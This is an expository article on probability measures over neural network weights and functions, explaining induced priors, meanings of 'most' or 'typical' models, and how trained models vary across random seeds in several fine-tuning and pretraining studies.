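# Priors over neural network parameters and the meaning of "typical" trained models

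## Networks, functions and probability measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets those numbers so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The network is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it also gives good outputs on inputs outside that collection. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, so a great many weight settings fit the examples equally well, including some that do badly on all other inputs. To explain why training still tends to produce good networks, researchers often claim that most of the settings that fit also generalise, or that the good solutions take up most of the space. Either claim requires a way of measuring size. Ordinary volume is a fairly obvious measure for weights, but the claim is usually about functions, which have no such obvious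 measure.

### One function, many weight settings

A fixed architecture, meaning a set number of layers and units connected in a particular way, defines a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) uses θ for the full list of weights and f_θ for the function the network computes with them. Parameter space is the set of all such lists, and function space is the set of input-output functions under discussion. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the term "parameter-function map" for the rule that sends θ to f_θ. Training changes θ, but how well the network generalises depends only on f_θ.

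Many weight settings can lead to the same function. Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x)

The network a₁σ(w₁x) + a₂σ(w₂x) has two hidden units, where σ is the ReLU activation, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. With (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) = (3, −1, 2, 5), it computes 2σ(3x) + 5σ(−x). Swapping the two hidden units, each with its incoming and outgoing weight, gives (−1, 3, 5, 2). This is a different point in the four-dimensional parameter space, but it computes the same function because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. A layer of h hidden units can be ordered in h! ways, which is about 8 × 10⁴⁷ for 40 units.

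Reordering is only one source of redundancy. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey, lists several others. With ReLU units, one can multiply w₁ by any positive number and divide a₁ by the same number without changing the function, so whole curves of weight settings share a function. With tanh units, the only such rescaling is to flip the signs of both w₁ and a₁.

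*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) uses the term "neutral space" for the set of all weight settings that compute a given function. The term comes from evolutionary biology, where many genotypes can produce one phenotype. The larger a function's neutral space, the more common the function is among random networks. Nearly every weight setting has the same number of copies that differ only in the order of the hidden units, so reordering explains little of the large differences in size between neutral spaces.

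### Measures and densities

A measure is a rule that assigns a size of zero or more to sets, so that the sizes of non-overlapping sets add up to the size of their union. Length, area and volume are measures. So is counting, where the size of a set is the number of its members. A probability measure is a measure that gives the whole space a size of 1.

Ordinary volume on parameter space is a measure but not a probability measure, because the whole space has infinite volume. A phrase like "90 per cent of all weight settings" therefore has no meaning unless we restrict the weights to a bounded region or choose a density over the space that integrates to 1.

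The usual way to weight a space is with a density, a function whose integral over a set, with respect to a reference measure chosen beforehand, is the probability of that set. For a bell curve on the real line, the reference measure is length, and the height of the curve is probability per unit length. This height is not a probability and can exceed 1. On a finite set, the natural reference measure is the counting measure, and the density at a point is the probability of that point.

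An example with one weight shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a weight w is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout. If we describe the same weight by v = 10w, the density drops to 0.1, because the same probability is spread over ten times the length. A nonlinear change of variable can also change the density's shape, even though the random weight is the same. With u = w², the density of u is 1/(2√u), which rises steeply as u approaches zero, from 0.5 at u = 1 to 5 at u = 0.01.

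Changing the description of a parameter does not change the probabilities of events, provided that the probability measure is transformed to match. For example, "w is less than ½" is the same event as "v is less than ¼". Its probability is ½ in the first description, and integrating the density of v, 1/(2√v), from 0 to ¼ also gives ½. In general, the new density is the old one multiplied by |dw/dv|, the local stretching factor, which exactly cancels the change in length. However, the point where the density is highest can change, which is why reparameterisation can affect claims about networks.

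### From random weights to a posterior over functions

A parameter prior is a probability measure on a network's weights, fixed before the data are seen. The usual choice is the initialisation distribution, from which software draws the weights before training, typically as independent Gaussian samples. Drawing weights from the parameter prior and applying the parameter-function map gives a random function, whose distribution is the induced prior. The induced prior assigns to a set A of functions the probability that the drawn weights lie in the neutral space of some function in A. This construction is called a push-forward, and it needs no notion of volume in function space.

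Suppose a single artificial neuron takes an input x of 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions, one for each way of labelling the two inputs. The label at x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the label at x = 1 on the sign of w + b. If w and b are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, their joint distribution is the same in every direction in the (w, b) plane, so the probability of a wedge with its tip at the origin is its angle divided by 360°. The lines b = 0 and w + b = 0 cut the plane into four wedges, one for each function, with angles of 135°, 45°, 135° and 45°.

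| Label at x = 0 | Label at x = 1 | Induced prior | Posterior, given label 1 at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Counting functions would give each of them probability ¼. Random weights make the two constant functions three times as likely as the other two.

The last column gives the posterior, which is the distribution over functions after conditioning on data. Suppose the training set holds one example, the input 1 with label 1. The likelihood is the probability of the training labels given a function, so it is 1 for the two functions that fit and 0 for the two that do not. Bayes' rule multiplies each function's prior by its likelihood and divides by the sum of these products, which is ½. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses the same construction for full-sized networks.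 Its posterior is the distribution one would get by repeatedly drawing random weights and keeping only those with zero training error. Because the likelihood is the same for every function that fits, their posterior probabilities differ only where their priors do.

When outputs are real-valued, an exact match with the training labels usually has prior probability zero, so one instead conditions on a training loss below some threshold or uses a likelihood that falls smoothly as the error grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that ordinary training that minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights is equivalent to maximising the posterior density over weights, given Gaussian noise in the labels and a Gaussian parameter prior.

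The posterior depends on the parameter prior. Shrinking the standard deviation of b in the example from 1 to about 0.58 (1/√3) lowers the prior probability of each constant function from 3/8 to 1/3, and the posterior probability of a constant function from 3/4 to 2/3. In larger networks, how much the prior matters depends on what one measures. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are 128 possible input strings, and so 2¹²⁸ possible functions. They ranked the functions by how often they appeared in samples of up to 10¹⁰ weight settings, and the curve of frequency against rank hardly changed when they switched between Gaussian and uniform parameter priors of several widths. From a fitted formula, they estimated that the probabilities of individual functions span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of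 that range is extrapolated, since probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰ cannot be measured with 10¹⁰ samples.

*Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks* (2023) studies networks with one real input, one hidden ReLU layer and one output. Each network computes a line with a finite number of kinks, and the distribution of the kinks depends heavily on the distribution of the weights. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns a different quantity. A curve of frequency against rank can keep its shape while the functions swap ranks, and the kinks of a function on the real line are a much finer detail than its labels on 128 strings.

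An optimiser such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, each computed from a few examples. The functions it reaches when training stops have their own distribution, separate from the prior and the posterior. Mingard and colleagues write this distribution as P_OPT(f|S), for an optimiser OPT and a training set S, and the posterior as P_B(f|S). Whether P_OPT is close to P_B has to be tested by experiment.

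### Where infinity enters

Any actual network has finitely many weights, so its parameter space is finite-dimensional and volume is defined there. A Gaussian over the weights is a well-defined probability measure, and so is the prior it induces over functions. Difficulties arise with claims about functions that don't refer to weights, and with claims about limits. Such claims can involve infinity in three ways.

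Continuous inputs make it harder to assign probabilities to functions. If an input can be any real number, no finite list of values determines an arbitrary function, and function space has infinitely many dimensions. A network with n weights reaches at most an n-dimensional surface inside it. A single function then usually has probability zero, so one has to assign probabilities to sets of functions. Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by what they call coarse-graining. They study two-class problems and define a function as its list of labels on the training images and a fixed set of test images. With k test images, at most 2ᵏ functions fit the training set, and each can have a nonzero probability. The drawback is that two networks count as the same function when they agree on those images, however much they differ elsewhere.

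Priors over functions also make it possible to take the limit of infinite width. Each added hidden unit adds dimensions to parameter space, so networks of width 100 and width 1,000 have parameter priors on different spaces, which cannot be compared directly. The priors they induce over functions can share a space, so the limit is taken there. For common architectures and a suitable scaling of the weights, the limit is a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian process is exact only at infinite width and is an approximation for real networks.

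Finer and finer input grids bring infinity in even when width stays fixed. One can replace a function by its values at k points, work with k numbers, and then let k grow. At every finite k there is ordinary volume, and densities make sense. The limit has no uniform measure to take volume's place, so a density against volume has no counterpart there. Mandel (2023), in *Introduction to Infinite Dimensional Statistics and Applications*, explains how Bayes' rule gets through regardless: one treats the measure as the primary object and its density as secondary. The posterior probability of a set A is then

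posterior(A) = c × (integral of the likelihood over A, against the prior)

with the constant c chosen so that the total is 1. The prior itself acts as the reference measure. What remains meaningful at infinite k is the ratio of posterior to prior, which is the likelihood up to a constant factor. This gives no help to someone who wants to know which function is most probable outright, because the ratio is only relative to the prior.

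### The form of a complete claim

A claim that most networks of some kind have some property is complete when it fits this form:

*Under measure M, on space X, given training condition C, the probability of property P is at least q.*

For example, for the single neuron, under the prior that independent standard Gaussian weights induce on the space of labellings of {0, 1}, the probability that the function is constant, given that the input 1 has label 1, is at least 3/4. The statement "Most networks that fit the data generalise" specifies the condition C and the property P only loosely. For P, it doesn't say how low an error counts as generalising. It also doesn't specify the measure M or whether the space X contains weights or functions.

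Statistical learning theory has claims of this kind with nothing left out. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits average error in terms of a prior fixed before the data arrive. Let U be the set of functions that fit all m training examples, Pr(U) its prior probability, and ε the error on new inputs averaged over the posterior. If some function in the space always fits perfectly, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training examples,

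−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/Pr(U)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

With 10,000 training examples, δ = 0.01, and a prior probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁻⁴³⁴) of fitting them all, the bound puts the average error below 10 per cent. Since error cannot be negative, more than half of the posterior probability must lie on functions with an error below 20 per cent. This is a "most" claim in the full sense. It involves two measures, the prior on functions and the distribution of the training examples.

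The theorem covers functions drawn from the posterior. To apply it to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that SGD samples the zero-error region close to uniformly, an assumption they call informal. Nothing in the mathematics supports it, so it has to be tested by measuring what SGD finds.

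## What "most", "generic" and "typical" can mean

A claim about "most", "generic" or "typical" networks can have at least five meanings, and it can be true under one and false under another. An example with a single random weight is enough to distinguish these meanings. Suppose we draw a weight w from a standard Gaussian and train it by gradient descent with very small steps on the loss (w² − 1)², whose two minima are at 1 and −1.

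| Meaning | What is true of w |
|---|---|
| Majority of probability | Before training, w lies between −1 and 1 with probability 0.68 |
| Probability one | Before training, w differs from 0 |
| Topological genericity | A generic w lies in a certain set of length zero, constructed below |
| Highest density | Before training, the density is highest at w = 0 |
| Frequency over training runs | Training ends at 1 in half of the runs and at −1 in the other half |

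Some of these already differ. The density is highest at 0, but w equals 0 with probability zero. Training ends at 1 or −1 with probability one, although these two points together had probability zero before training.

"Most" usually suggests a majority of probability. Whether a property has a majority depends on the measure, as with the constant functions of the single neuron.

A property holds with probability one if the exceptions have total probability zero, even if some exist. On a finite-dimensional parameter space, such claims are often less sensitive to the choice of prior. If the exceptions fill zero volume, the property has probability one under every parameter prior that has a density with respect to volume, including Gaussian and uniform priors of any width. For example, under any such prior, with probability one no two hidden units start with exactly the same incoming weight.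 The guarantee covers only random draws from the prior. Pruning deliberately moves a network into a set of zero volume by setting some weights to exactly zero, and in the example above, training moved w into such a set.

### Generic sets of length zero

Topological genericity is defined using open and dense sets rather than a measure. A set of real numbers is open if each of its points has an interval around it that lies entirely in the set. It is dense if every interval, however short, contains at least one of its points. Under the standard definition, which Hunt, Sauer and Yorke use in *Prevalence*, a property is generic if the set where it holds contains a countable intersection of open dense sets. "Countable" means that the sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

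An open dense set sounds like nearly everything, but it can be very short. The rational numbers, meaning all fractions, can be written in a list r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. Choose a small number ε. Put an open interval of length ε/2 around r₁, one of length ε/4 around r₂, one of length ε/8 around r₃, and continue through the list. Let U be the union of these intervals. U is open because it consists of open intervals, and it is dense because every interval on the line contains a fraction. Yet its total length is at most

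ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε

The density of a standard Gaussian never exceeds 0.4, so w falls in U with probability at most 0.4ε, which is 0.4 per cent for ε = 0.01.

Repeating the construction with ε = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a sequence of unions, and the points that lie in all of them form a set G. The length of G is at most ε for every ε in the sequence, so it is zero. G is also a countable intersection of open dense sets, so lying in G is a generic property. G contains every fraction and, by a theorem of René Baire, uncountably many other points. A generic number therefore lies in G, but a Gaussian or uniform random number misses G with probability one, so the two meanings of "almost all" give opposite answers.

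Such sets also arise naturally. Hunt and colleagues collect several examples, including one that the mathematician Vladimir Arnold studied. A point moves around a circle in steps, each combining a fixed rotation with a disturbance of size ε that depends on the point's position. For any ε between 0 and 1, the rotations that allow the motion to settle into a stable repeating cycle form an open dense set, whose total length shrinks to zero as ε does. When ε is small, a stable cycle is therefore topologically typical but unlikely for a rotation picked at random.

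Genericity is still useful for proving that something exists, because Baire's theorem guarantees that a generic set is not empty. Stefan Banach used this to show that some continuous functions have no slope at any point. Genericity can also be used in function spaces, which have no ordinary volume. Taylor (2019), in *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations*, considered it as a substitute for "almost every" on a space of continuous functions, but objected that it has no probabilistic interpretation and conflicts with ordinary volume even in finite dimensions. Hunt and colleagues designed an alternative, prevalence, for statements about likelihood.

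The conflict disappears for many properties that people call generic in work on networks. Often the exceptions are the solutions of a polynomial equation in the weights, such as w₁ = w₂ or w₁w₄ = w₂w₃. Unless every weight setting solves the equation, its solutions have zero volume, and the remaining settings form an open dense set. The property is then generic and has probability one. In other cases, a proof that a property is generic gives no lower bound on how often a random network has it.

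### The peak of a density and the location of its samples

"Most likely" often refers to the point where a density is highest. A Gaussian's peak is a fair guide to where its samples lie in one dimension, but a very poor one in many dimensions.

Take a network with 1,000,000 weights, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. At distance r from the origin, the joint density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), so the peak is at the origin, where every weight is zero. The squared distance of a sample from this peak is

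r² = w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₀₀₀₀₀₀²

Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 1,000,000 and standard deviation √2,000,000, or about 1,414. The distance r is therefore close to 1,000. Near that value, a change of 1,414 in r² corresponds to a change of 1,414/(2 × 1,000) in r, so r has a standard deviation of about 0.7. More than 99.99 per cent of samples lie at a distance of between 997 and 1,003 from the peak.

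The reason is that probability is density times volume. The density is e³⁷⁵⁰⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁶²⁸⁶⁰) times higher at distance 500 than at distance 1,000. But halving the radius of a ball in a million dimensions divides its volume by 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰), so the smaller volume near the peak outweighs the higher density.

The network at the peak has all its weights and biases at zero, so it outputs zero for every input, which random networks of this kind practically never do. A statement true of the highest-density weight setting can therefore be false of nearly every network drawn from the same prior. This affects MAP estimates, which select the point of highest posterior density.

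The same problem arises with discrete probabilities. If a coin with a 60 per cent chance of heads is tossed 1,000 times, the single most probable sequence is all heads. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but there are about 10²⁹⁰ such sequences, and nearly all samples have between 540 and 660 heads. Similarly, one function in a finite set can be more probable than each of the others, while nearly all of the probability lies on functions that don't resemble it.

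### Training runs as samples

A claim about trained networks can use a probability distribution that doesn't require choosing a measure on function space. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) defines a model recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw. The recipe includes the starting model or architecture, the data, the optimiser and its settings, the software, and a rule for which choices are random. Software generates those choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples, from a number called the random seed. On a fixed machine that computes reproducibly, a recipe and a seed together determine one trained model.

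Drawing the seed at random therefore gives a probability distribution over trained models. Like the induced prior, this distribution is a push-forward, but the map now includes all of training. Recording only the function each model computes gives the distribution that Mingard and colleagues write as P_OPT. "Most models trained this way have property P" is then a complete claim once the recipe and the property are specified. One can test it by training repeatedly and counting the models that have P, without first settling whether training samples solutions by volume.

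A claim about "typical" trained models depends on what varies between training runs. In one study the random seed may set only the order of the data, while in another it also sets the initial weights or selects the training examples. These choices give different distributions over trained models, and a property can be nearly constant under one but vary a lot under another.

### What n runs can establish

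Suppose that a fraction p of all runs of a recipe produce a model with some property. The chance that n independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that n such runs leave open at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none showing the property | Highest rate left open at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
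| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If 50 runs show no instance of a property, the recipe may still produce it in up to nearly 6 per cent of runs. One instance in 50 raises this upper limit to 9.1 per cent. Both limits are Clopper–Pearson bounds, an exact method that covers any number of instances and that Choi and colleagues also use.

The confidence level describes the method. If the true rate were above 5.8 per cent, fewer than 1 in 20 batches of 50 runs would contain no instance. A 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 5.8 per cent is a different claim, and it would require a prior over the rate. With a uniform prior, the 95 per cent limit is 5.7 per cent, so the distinction makes little numerical difference here.

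Showing that "most" models have a property takes far fewer runs than showing that exceptions are rare. If at most half of all runs had the property, the chance of finding it in five out of five would be at most 1 in 32, or 3.1 per cent. Five successes out of five are therefore enough to conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, that most runs have the property. Showing at the same confidence that 99 per cent of runs have it takes 299 runs without an exception.

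These figures assume that the runs are independent, that the researchers chose the property and the number of runs beforehand, and that they counted every run, including any they would have preferred to discard.

### What repeated fine-tuning shows

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times, starting from the same copy each time. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a narrower task, which here was judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples.

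On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, any two models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on sentence pairs where simple shortcuts fail. In one group, the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on this group ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

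On the first test, the 100 runs therefore support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 97 per cent of all runs of this recipe would score 83.6 per cent or higher. This calculation is valid even though 83.6 per cent is the lowest score observed in those runs. The same distribution over runs gives a narrow range of scores on the first test but a very wide range on swapped sentences, so no single score describes the typical model on swapped sentences.

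McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many minima that are equally attractive to the optimiser. Later work on the same 100 models fits this idea. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) grouped the models by whether low-loss paths connect them in parameter space. The groups nearly matched the split between models that relied on word overlap and models that did relatively well on these harder examples.

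*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a general problem. A training setup is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ elsewhere. Choi and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that models differing only in their seed behave differently once the data shift. A narrow range of test scores therefore doesn't show that typical models behave similarly.

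A small test set can instead make models look more different than they are. Two models with the same error rate over all possible examples will usually score differently on a few hundred of them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. The paper estimates that these figures would be 0.21 and 2.08 over the full distribution of examples. That leaves only about 7 per cent of the smaller model's measured variance, compared with about 86 per cent of the larger model's.

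Choi and colleagues ran the largest of the 2026 studies described here. They fine-tuned nine language models to detect false answers to questions, using training sets of four sizes. They ran each of the 36 resulting recipes 59 times, for a total of 2,124 runs. The random seed determined the order of the data, the initial values of any new weights and which training examples were drawn from a larger pool. They counted a run as a failure if its balanced accuracy, which weights true and false answers equally, was below 70 per cent on a fixed set of 500 examples.

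One recipe used RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with 2,000 training examples. Most of its 59 runs scored about 97 per cent, but 12 failed, several scoring close to chance. The average was 88.4 per cent, a score almost no run had. So an average can be as unrepresentative as the peak of a density. Of the 27 recipes whose average passed the 70 per cent bar, 15 failed in more than a tenth of their runs.

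Larger models can still have this problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the 3.4 percentage points of sampling error expected from a benchmark of 1,000 questions. The researchers had previously compared recipes using single runs. After seeing this variation, they concluded that some of the differences they had reported were too small for that method to detect.

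### Repeating training from scratch

Fine-tuning runs usually share a starting model, so they show only the outcomes reachable from one set of weights. Repeating the original training takes much more compute. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated it in *PolyPythias* for five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They added nine runs to the existing one at each size, for 50 in total. The seed changed both the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

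Average performance was mostly stable. The researchers looked for runs whose accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, on four tasks where all the models did better than chance. They found two, both at 410 million parameters, and only these two runs had sudden spikes in training loss. Two outliers in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 56 per cent (an exact 95 per cent interval), and none in ten, the result at each smaller size, is compatible with a rate of up to 26 per cent. The runs therefore don't establish that 410-million-parameter models are less stable than those of any one smaller size.

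Individual answers varied more between seeds than average accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues compared models using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always choose the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Late in training, kappa between seeds was about 0.5. Two models can answer the same share of questions correctly while giving different answers to many of them, so "typical accuracy" and "typical answers" need separate measurements.

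How closely runs with different seeds agree also depends on model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that different runs assign to the next piece of text. These became similar early in training, then diverged sharply. Later, the larger models slowly converged again, faster as size increased, but the smaller ones never did. Runs agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. Studies of small models, which researchers can afford to train many times, may therefore overestimate how much large models differ between seeds.

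Two studies of pre-pretraining show that how much results vary between training runs can depend on the setup and on the property measured. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on an artificial language, such as strings of matching brackets, before it sees ordinary text. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) ran each setup three times, and some setups helped in one run and hurt in another. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) also used three seeds per approach. Its main benefit was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

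Three runs are too few to support either conclusion well. If gains and losses were equally likely, all three runs would show a gain one time in eight. The similar size of the three main gains is better evidence than their shared sign, but it still gives little information about rare outcomes.

### From one recipe to all recipes

"Most models trained with this recipe" has a definite meaning because the recipe determines a distribution over trained models. "Most models one could train" covers many recipes, each with its own distribution, so its meaning is indefinite until we specify how much weight each recipe gets.

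In the study by Choi and colleagues, for example, BERT-base failed in 0 of 59 runs and RoBERTa-base failed in 46 of 59, with 500 training examples and the same training procedure. If these rates are exact, and RoBERTa-base gets a share s of the weight and BERT-base gets the rest, the overall failure rate is 0.78s. Most models then fail if s is above 0.64, and most succeed if it is below. The experiments give no evidence about which value of s is correct.

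Small changes to a recipe can matter as much as a different starting model. Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, failed in 21 per cent of runs under one recipe and 2 per cent under another. The recipes differed in the number and placement of the trained weights, the learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps), the length of training and the prompt. Switching BERT-base from question-and-answer data to dialogue, with the same optimiser settings, raised failures from 0 of 59 runs to 20 of 29.

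Giving every recipe equal weight still leaves "most" ambiguous, because some settings are continuous and a uniform distribution over them depends on the scale used. Suppose the learning rate ranges from 0.00001 to 0.001. A uniform distribution over this range puts 91 per cent of the weight above 0.0001. A uniform distribution over the logarithm of the learning rate, which is commonly used to search for good values, puts 50 per cent there. A property that occurs only above 0.0001 could therefore belong to up to 91 per cent of models under the first weighting but at most half under the second.

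One could instead weight recipes by how often people use them. That gives a meaningful population, but one made up of published or deployed models, which people don't choose at random. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 200 fine-tuned language models, drawn at random from a pool of widely downloaded ones. Of the 110 that listed a fixed seed, 92 used the number 42, usually because the software fills it in by default. Developers also select which models to release. If a recipe fails in 20 per cent of runs and a developer releases the best of three, the released model is a failure only 0.8 per cent of the time, because all three runs would have to fail.

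If a property holds in at least 90 per cent of runs under every training recipe in a specified set, it holds in at least 90 per cent of runs under any mixture of them, so we can make this claim without choosing how to weight the recipes. It is harder to establish than a claim about one particular mixture, because a single recipe that falls below 90 per cent refutes it, and it doesn't extend to recipes outside the set.

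## Why a space of functions has no uniform measure

Ordinary volume treats all weight settings alike, but no measure can do the same for functions of a continuous input. The proof is short.

Taylor takes "alike" to mean that shifting a set should leave its size unchanged, which is called translation invariance. For example, if a number is uniform on [0, 1] and we add a constant a to it, we expect the result to be uniform on [a, a + 1]. In a finite-dimensional space, translation invariance determines volume except for the choice of unit. In a function space, a shift adds one fixed function to every function in the set.

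### The theorem and its proof

The distance between two continuous functions on [0, 1] can be defined as the largest vertical gap between their graphs. The ball of radius r around f is then the set of continuous functions less than r from f. Suppose that some translation-invariant measure gives every ball a size, and that the unit ball (radius 1, around the zero function) has a finite size V.

For each positive integer n, let gₙ be the function with a triangular spike of height ½ between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n, and zero everywhere else. The spikes don't overlap, so any two of these functions are exactly ½ apart. The balls of radius ¼ around them are disjoint, because if a function were less than ¼ from two of them, those two would be less than ½ apart. All the balls lie inside the unit ball, since the functions in them have values between −¼ and ¾.

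Each small ball is a shifted copy of every other, so they all have the same size s. Any N of them fit into the unit ball without overlapping, so Ns ≤ V for every N, where V is the size of the unit ball. If s were positive, Ns would exceed V for large enough N, so s must be 0.

The last step uses the space's separability, meaning that some countable list of functions comes arbitrarily close to every function in it. The polynomials with rational coefficients form such a list. The balls of radius ¼ around these polynomials cover the whole space. Each ball has size zero, and a countable sum of zeros is zero, so the whole space has size zero.

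The same argument works with radii r and r/4 in place of 1 and ¼. A translation-invariant measure on this space therefore gives every ball infinite size or every ball size zero, and in the second case the whole space has size zero. Hunt and colleagues prove this for every infinite-dimensional separable Banach space, a class that includes most function spaces in common use.

If we record only a function's values at k inputs, the unit ball becomes a k-dimensional cube with sides of length 2, which holds 4ᵏ smaller cubes with sides of length ½. That is 4 small cubes for one input and about 10⁶⁰ for a hundred. Each small cube has a positive share of the volume for any finite k, but that share shrinks to zero as k grows. If we included all inputs, "90 per cent of continuous functions" would have to be a ratio of one infinite size to another.

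### What the theorem leaves

The theorem rules out only measures that are translation-invariant, finite on some ball, and not zero everywhere. The counting measure, which assigns each set the number of functions in it, is translation-invariant, but the theorem doesn't rule it out because every ball contains infinitely many functions. Many measures are not translation-invariant, including every prior induced by random weights and the Gaussian measures that arise from infinitely wide networks.

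One can also build something that looks uniform by confining it to a small part of the space. Consider the random function

f(x) = c₁ sin(πx) + c₂ sin(2πx) + c₃ sin(3πx) + …

where each coefficient cₙ is independent and uniform between −1/n² and 1/n². The possible functions form a compact set, which means that every infinite sequence of them has a subsequence converging to a member of the set. In finite dimensions, the compact sets are the closed and bounded ones. In infinite dimensions they are much thinner. No compact set contains a ball, because the centres of infinitely many disjoint balls of equal radius form a sequence with no converging subsequence.

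This measure depends heavily on the widths of the intervals. Shrinking every interval by 1 per cent gives a new measure. Under the original measure, the chance that the first N coefficients all fall in the smaller intervals is 0.99ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows. The set of functions whose coefficients all fall in the smaller intervals therefore has probability zero under the original measure and one under the new measure, so the two measures are mutually singular even though their intervals are nearly identical.

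Tiny shifts have the same effect. Add to every draw the function

0.001 × [sin(πx) + sin(2πx)/8 + sin(3πx)/27 + …]

which never exceeds 0.0013 in absolute value. This moves the nth coefficient by a fraction 0.0005/n of the length of its interval, so the coefficient stays inside with probability 1 − 0.0005/n. Because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, the product of these probabilities is zero. A shift too small to see on a graph has moved the random function, with probability one, out of the set where it always lay before.

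Choosing a different measure does not avoid this. Hunt and colleagues cite a theorem that covers every measure built from countably many pieces of finite size, including all probability measures. On an infinite-dimensional function space, every such measure has some set of size zero that gains positive size when shifted. This never happens with a Gaussian in parameter space, where changing the Gaussian's width also doesn't affect which properties have probability one. In function space, even which properties have probability one depends on the measure.

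### Independent values at every input

One might try to get around the theorem by starting from the grid. For k inputs, one can draw each value independently and uniformly from [0, 1], which gives ordinary volume on a k-dimensional cube. Alabert, Caballero and colleagues (2014), in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum*, point out that a classical theorem of Andrei Kolmogorov guarantees that a random function with such independent, uniform values exists for a set of inputs of any size. When the inputs are all the points in [0, 1], the result is a product measure on the set of all functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1].

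This measure is even translation-invariant if the values wrap around, so that going past 1 leads back to 0. Adding a fixed function to every draw then leaves the distribution unchanged. This does not contradict the theorem, because every small ball is contained in sets of arbitrarily small probability. To lie within 0.1 of a given function, the random function must come within 0.1 of it at any k inputs we choose, which has probability at most 0.2ᵏ.

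The continuous functions are just as negligible under this measure. Two independent uniform values on [0, 1] differ by less than 0.1 with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The 100 inputs 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99 can be split into 50 separate pairs of neighbours. A function whose slope never reaches 10 changes by less than 0.1 within every pair. The random function does this with probability 0.19⁵⁰, or about 10⁻³⁶. With 1,000 inputs, the probability is about 10⁻³⁶¹.

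A continuous function can be steeper than that, but there is always a number n such that its neighbouring values differ by less than 0.1 on every grid of n or more equally spaced inputs. For any fixed n, the random function meets this condition with probability zero, since 0.19 to the power of half the number of inputs tends to zero as the number of inputs grows. Combining the cases n = 1, 2, 3 and so on still gives probability zero, so all continuous functions lie inside a set of probability zero.

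The functions that carry the probability take values arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 in every interval, however short. Alabert and colleagues note that when the values are Gaussian instead of uniform, almost all of the functions have neither an upper nor a lower bound.

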